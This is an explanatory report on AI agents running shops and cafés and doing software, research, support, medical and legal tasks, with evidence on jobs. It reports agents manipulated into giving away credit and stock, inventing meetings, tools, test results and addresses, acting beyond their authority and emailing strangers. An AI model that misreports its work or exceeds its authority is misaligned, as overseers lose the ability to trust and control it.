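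1. The agent announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It offered one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price.
2. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
3. Another customer, Ben, offered $1,000 for 1,000 of those credits. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing.
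4. Ben asked it to do the sum correctly. The agent apologised for the misunderstanding and agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000.
5. The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. He had paid nothing, and after he spent another $13 of credit on Happy Hour orders, the shop still owed him $48,987 in goods.

Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the combined sales of all seven machines, though it was only a loss on paper. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance, still listing Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", and eventually cancelled the orders.

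Ben's arithmetic was right, and the agent gave in without reconsidering the price. Another customer had asked the agent to include trust and business scores in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was trying harder to raise those scores than to make a profit. Andon Labs found that reminding the agent of its profit goal often helped, but someone had to notice that it needed reminding.

In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a MacBook, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

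### New models, new rules and a manager

By December 2025, Claudius had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had also changed much of the set-up:

| Problem in the first shop | What Anthropic added | What followed |
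|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost | A stock system that always shows the purchase price, and an instruction to research price and delivery before quoting | Higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times |
| Discounts and gifts | A second agent as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many gifts, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
| One agent doing everything | A third agent to design and sell branded goods | A decent profit on many of its products |

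The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline. It refused over a hundred requests for leniency toward customers, but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In one message, it told Claudius to "Build the empire" and said sales were $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, although the other figures in the message give a shortfall of $12,350.80. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic rewrote their prompts. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite its chief executive.

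The branded-goods agent, which had its own products and tools, was more useful than the agent that supervised Claudius. It took work off Claudius, while the supervisor and Claudius mostly agreed with each other. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the clear separation between the branded-goods agent's job and Claudius's.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and prompts also changed and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic counts the required price and delivery checks among the most effective changes, so some of the gain probably came from giving Claudius less freedom to improvise.

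The agents remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned a 1958 US law against onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and beyond its authority. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee claimed to speak for a whole part of the company, and Claudius announced that a human colleague had been chosen as chief executive.

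Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test Claudius in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

### A shop and a café with human staff

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow run by an agent called Luna. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna had a $100,000 budget, a credit card, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, hired two people, and found painters and a contractor to fit out the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' shops and cafés have a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics.

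Luna answered sceptics in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*. It claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to consult "the Board" when tools broke or it had doubts about strategy. One sceptic had asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from people's. Logs would be much better evidence than Luna's own description, because an agent's account of its work can be false. Claudius, for example, wrote up a meeting that never took place.

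People did a good deal of the shop's work. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits, legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the pay. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

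The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna also calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, to break even. If it meant sales, only $7,500 a month would be left after the $7,500 rent to cover wages and the cost of the goods, so the estimate looks too low. In September, Slashdot relayed a report by the news site SFGATE that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. One visit doesn't show what a typical day is like, but without much better sales the $100,000 budget can't last long, since it would cover only 13 months of rent even with no other costs.

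Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, so the shop stayed shut for three days.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

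In August, Luna dismissed an employee, the first time an AI manager had done so as far as Andon Labs knew. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Andon Labs' staff prompted Luna to review the employee's record against its own handbook. Luna then decided to dismiss the employee, but recommended that a person break the news. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but in this case people initiated the review that led to the dismissal.

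A remaining employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about Luna's failure to make money than about being fired.

### Agents that bargained for their owners

Project Deal gave agents a much narrower role. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then traded on Slack for a week, with no human involvement until people met to exchange the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

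The agents mostly did what their owners wanted, though one bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on moving into a new home.

Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people, for comparison only. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Those with Opus completed about two more deals. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

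Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did, at 4.06 compared with 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. The other evidence comes from 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred what they got with Opus, and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If people had no real preference, at least 17 would still choose Opus about one time in six by chance, so this result can't show whether they noticed.

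Project Deal went more smoothly than the shops, but it was an easier test. The agents traded for a week among colleagues, none of them had to keep a business solvent, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive.

### HurumoAI and AI Village

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it with agents, including its chief executive and its chief technology officer, Ash Roy. The agents had email, Slack accounts and phone numbers. Ratliff wrote in Wired that Roy called him to report finished user tests and a 40% improvement in mobile performance, none of which was real. The software also saved the agents' claims to their memory files, so an agent could later repeat a made-up claim as fact.

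HurumoAI's agents usually did nothing until something prompted them, and then they didn't stop on their own. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents sent more than 150 messages planning it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them. With help from a computer science student, he limited how many times each agent could speak in a meeting. After about three months, HurumoAI had a working prototype of an app that wastes time on the internet on its user's behalf.

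AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage since April 2025, gives agents from several model developers their own computers, a shared chat and a public goal. The agents agree in the chat who will do what. They raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project and later organised, with human help, a gathering in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

The agents were less reliable when dealing with strangers. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, the project's Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. By Sage's own account, most contained factual errors or inventions. Most of the emails never arrived because the agents had also made up the addresses.

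That December the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Other well-known programmers, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, received similar messages. The organisers hadn't told the agents to email anyone, but an agent with an email account and a vague instruction to be kind could easily write to strangers. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, though agents can fail to follow such an instruction.

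### Which failures faded

In Project Vend, Claudius sold below cost much less often once the software showed it what it had paid for items. The all-night conversations also stopped after a change of prompts. The organisers could describe both failures in advance and write a rule or build a tool to address them.

Forgetting has been a more persistent problem. Claudius went back on its discount policy in 2025, and Luna, which ran on newer technology, lost track of its lateness policy in 2026. Agents also kept ordering things without considering where they would go, as Mona did with the eggs.

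Agents running on OpenAI's models also made things up. Andon Labs caught one on GPT-5 describing a tool it didn't have, which it said could fill Amazon shopping carts. When an employee challenged it, the agent supplied the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented four members of a pricing team. It is unclear whether newer models do this less, because the published accounts of the 2026 shops are mostly about ordering and staffing.

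The jobs also became harder as the models improved. Claudius had a fridge in a lunchroom, while Luna had to pay rent and manage employees, so the loss at Andon Market doesn't show that newer models are worse at running a shop. Measuring progress would require running the same business with only the model changed. Project Deal did roughly that for bargaining, and the stronger model did better. Nobody gave a human manager the same shop and budget as Luna, and a person might have lost money too.

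The organisers also benefit from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Market a store with no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile at its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that humans in the loop provide "a mirage". Yet a human check stopped the sale of $5 MacBooks. The benefit from publicity may well lead Andon Labs to leave out uneventful weeks, which outsiders would need to judge how often things go wrong. It probably doesn't lead the company to hide failures, since failures such as exploding eggs attract at least as much attention as a good week's sales.

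Most of the vending machines' customers worked at AI companies, so they weren't typical. They tried to trick the agents several times a day, far more often than ordinary customers would. They were also more forgiving. Most people who had really paid for a laptop would be upset to learn that the agent had made up the order.

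## Which professional tasks have agents taken over?

Few employers have gone as far as Andon Labs, which gave an agent a whole shop to run. Most give agents particular tasks within a job, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer, and leave the rest to people. Nearly all the figures on how much work agents do come from companies that sell the agents or save money by using them.

### Software

A coding agent starts from a description of a bug or a requested feature. It finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail. It then proposes merging the changes into the shared code. At most large companies, an engineer has to approve them before they are merged.

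AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and engineers approve it, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) in *Cloud Next ‘26*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Pichai doesn't explain what counts as AI-generated, so the 75% may include single suggested lines that engineers accepted as well as whole features written by agents. He also wrote that agents and engineers had finished one complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called his claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check", and he made them at an event where Google launched a platform for managing agents.

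Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments that never reach production.

| Who reports it | Date | Share written by AI | What it covers |
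|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chief executive | April 2025 | About 30% | Code at Microsoft |
| A study in the journal *Science* | January 2026 | About 29% | Python functions on GitHub from the US |
| An Anthropic spokesperson | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Google's chief executive | April 2026 | 75% | New code at Google |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |

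Only the *Science* study comes from outside the companies. Fortune (2026) describes it, along with the Microsoft figure and Anthropic's January range. The study covers public code in one language, and its data must be older than the spring figures, so it can't confirm or refute the companies' claims. It does suggest that AI companies are a poor guide to how programmers elsewhere were working at the time.

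### Why a share of the code is not a share of the job

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her week typing code and the rest working out what to build, reviewing colleagues' changes and finding out why something broke. If an agent takes over 80% of the typing without taking up any of her time, she saves 24% of her week and can do about 1.3 times as much work as before. Even if the agent did all the typing, she could do only about 1.4 times as much, since the other 70% would still take as long. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit because its agents produce code faster than people can review it.

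Claude's share of the code can also rise without engineers writing any less. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the rest would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times that output. These figures are rough because the share is for the whole company and some of the lines not credited to Claude weren't typed by a person either. Still, most of Claude's code seems to be code that engineers would not otherwise have written. In an example Anthropic gives from April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years, so in practice nobody would have done it.

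Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Its caution is justified, since METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects.

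Engineers now mostly set the goal, direct the agent and check the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* opens with an Anthropic engineer who hadn't written any code in five months.

### One engineer and 535,496 lines

The port of Bun is the best-documented case of agents doing a large software job from beginning to end. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May:

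1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then listed how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and Sumner read over both documents.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth made the corrections.
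3. Agents repeated this for all 1,448 files, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. Two minutes into the first attempt they were interfering with each other's unsaved work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible.
4. Agents corrected the errors that the compiler reported, and then worked through failing tests until every test passed on every supported system.
5. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new code on 14 May.

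He could not have read all 1,009,272 lines the change added, since that would have meant reading two and a half lines a second, ten hours a day, for 11 days. Instead he read what the agents reported and, when they made a mistake, changed their instructions to keep it from recurring. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

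The task suited agents unusually well because the old program already defined the correct behaviour in every detail. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, with over a million individual checks, that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. An engineer building something new usually has neither. The tests still missed some faults, and Sumner lists 19 known ones that the port introduced, all since fixed. One arose because a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust keeps in the version developers test but leaves out of the version users get, so the fault appeared only in the users' version.

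Sumner says the port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He has an interest in the comparison, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, for much of the work. The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. Anthropic first shipped the new Bun in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, about six weeks after the port began. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun in it. This supports Sumner's claim that the port is in everyday use, but it can't confirm his count of 128 old bugs fixed.

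### AI research

In Anthropic's tests, agents did best at research when people had already chosen the question and decided how to score the answer. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

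In a broader test, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

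Anthropic tested judgement separately, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent with these results may be a useful adviser, but they are weak support for letting it run the project.

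In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

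The word "leads" is misleading for AL4, because someone who leads a project usually also decides what it is for. At AL4, a person still supplies the prompt and supervises. AL3, where people direct the AI closely, was still the most common level by a wide margin. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% must have been at AL3.

Claude models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that is too generous to its own contribution would raise the figure. The choice of records would also raise it, because a message announcing a finished task leaves a clearer trace than a researcher's thinking about which task to start. Neither problem easily explains a rise from under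 1% to 26% in six months, unless the raters or the records also changed, so the trend is more believable than the level. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

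In November, METR, an outside group, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had interviewed staff and seen test scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR didn't check the 26%, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. But a doubling of pace would be hard to explain if the agents' work were mostly worthless. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was hard to say exactly how much.

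### Customer service

A customer service agent reads a customer's message, looks up the account and applies the company's policy. It issues the refund or changes the booking if its tools allow, and passes anything else to a person. Companies can easily count the conversations, but they have a much harder time telling whether a customer who stopped writing got what they wanted.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that customers now finished in under two minutes, down from 11. But at 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would occupy about 2,600 full-time staff for a month, rather than 700. Either staff had been handling several chats at once,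 or Klarna assumed that many of the conversations would never have reached a person.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that a customer could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, though many headlines treated the change as the end of the experiment, and gave up only the attempt to do without people as a fallback. That November, by Klarna's own count, the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

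Salesforce sells an agent product called Agentforce and uses it on its own help site. Early in 2025 it reported that the agents had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to people. The other 14% were neither resolved nor passed on, presumably because the customer gave up or went elsewhere. In September its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000.

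Salesforce changed the product but didn't bring those jobs back. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some of their confidence in language models and were moving Agentforce towards fixed rules. Vivint, a home security company, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce solved this by replacing the instruction with an ordinary automatic trigger.

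Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the clearest reversal. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was right, the reduction came to about nine calls a working day for each job, which is a light load for a call centre. The Finance Sector Union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said the roles were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

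The bank's mistake became known because the phone staff could see the call queue and had a union to speak for them. Klarna's and Salesforce's figures were not tested in a comparable way, so they are weaker evidence than their precision makes them seem.

### Medicine and law

Agents have also started to do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions automatically for $4 each. The state suspended some of its rules for the company during the trial. Doctronic's system confirms that the patient is in Utah, retrieves the prescription history and asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

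The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system can't start a new treatment, so a person has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone in that class. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

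A review of 250 renewals would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the system made a serious error in 1.2% of cases, there would be about a 5% chance that the review found none. Doctronic supported its application with a comparison in which its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is the company's own, comes from a different task, and measures agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes.

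In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its system reads the invoice, writes to the debtor (a first letter costs £2) and, if that fails, prepares the court documents and guides the client as far as a trial.

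The client must approve each step before the system takes it. The system doesn't suggest case law, because language models often invent court decisions. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the firm sends out, and the firm must carry professional indemnity insurance like any other. Co-founder Philip Young, a lawyer, said he would check every document at first and later only a sample. The regulator judged whether the firm's safeguards were adequate, so its approval doesn't show how many debts the system recovers or how it compares with a solicitor.

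Both services handle a narrow, repetitive task that many customers didn't think was worth paying a professional to do. A business owed £300 could rarely justify paying a solicitor to chase the debt, so Garfield.Law may be doing work that would otherwise not have been done, much like Claude's 800 fixes.

### Hiring people for errands

Agents can't do physical tasks such as collecting a parcel, so some services let them hire people to do it. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents search the listings and make bookings through an interface for programs. Within days, the site claimed that tens of thousands of people were willing to work, but that figure doesn't show how many got jobs.

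Reece Rogers, the Wired reporter who had posed as an agent on Moltbook, made himself available for hire there. After two days he had earned nothing, and much of the work he found was publicity for AI companies. One reporter's experience in the site's first weeks can't show how it has done since. There is better evidence that agents hire people through ordinary channels, as Luna did to fit out Andon Market.

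## Have agents replaced workers?

"Agents are replacing workers" can mean that agents do some tasks employees used to do, that agents do whole jobs, or that companies employ fewer people as a result. The port of Bun and Doctronic's prescription renewals establish only the first claim, because an engineer whose agent writes most of her code still has a job, and her company may hire more engineers if software becomes cheaper to make.

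*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. The study used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. But it included only tasks that suit a language model, so its results can't show how much of a whole job an agent could do unattended.

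### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs, because it gives agents complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, launched it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work and a professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

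An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version, and each judges whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

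The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also audited all the work that the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. For one project that required an eight-minute video, an agent submitted eight seconds of video.

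The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the results to July, and The Decoder both report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Developers have released newer models since then, so the best current score is probably higher.

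Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

A customer would also have to find the good work among the bad. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. Software can't yet check this work reliably. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did.

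Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it spent the full budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost is lower because Fable 5 usually finished within the budget, but that cost doesn't include the time people spend checking the work.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that agents could do a freelancer's whole job. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring and project management. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same point about this index and two similar tests, whose tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Part of a designer's job is finding out what a client wants when the client isn't sure, but the tasks in the index already specify this. Andon Labs' shops are a better test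 of an open-ended job. The agents there needed a good deal of human help and still struggled to make money.

### What companies report

Large companies are using more agents, but few can identify an effect on their profits. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% had moved beyond trials and were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in any one department was much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, among companies of all sizes, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

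In the same survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro. The earnings question covers all kinds of AI, so a company that gained only from a chatbot counts the same as one whose agents run the help desk. The answers are also respondents' own impressions, and an employee may know little about what affected the company's earnings.

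Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to review code and decide what to release, a limit Anthropic has also run into. Employers therefore have much less reason to cut staff than the rise in coding activity suggests.

The US Census Bureau also surveys firms, and its respondents are far more typical of American business than McKinsey's. By August 2026, 22% of US firms said they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question, though this figure also covers every kind of AI. Agents can't have replaced many people at the majority of firms that still use no AI, but the firms that do use it may employ a disproportionate share of workers.

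### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction labouring is not.

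Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

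A 19% gap can arise even if no young workers lose their jobs, because it also widens when young people choose less exposed work. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten become electricians instead of programmers. The groups now number 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, yet all 200 people have work. In the real data, total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%, which is still a poor result given that employment grew in every older group.

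The gap opened because hiring fell, not because employers dismissed people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If AI caused the drop in hiring, it has mostly kept young people from getting these jobs, and no one can identify a particular worker whom an agent replaced.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Their data, from ADP, don't record whether a firm used AI, let alone agents, and the firms are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't look it up. Their best evidence for a link comes from records of what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly worked on tasks with it.

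Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared the most and least exposed groups after adjusting for some of the differences:

| Adjusted for | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
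| All three | −8.0 points |

The last estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It is also hard to say whether adjusting for degrees is right. The adjustment removes a rival cause if the pandemic damaged students' education, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job.

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole economy but may be a reasonable one for office work.

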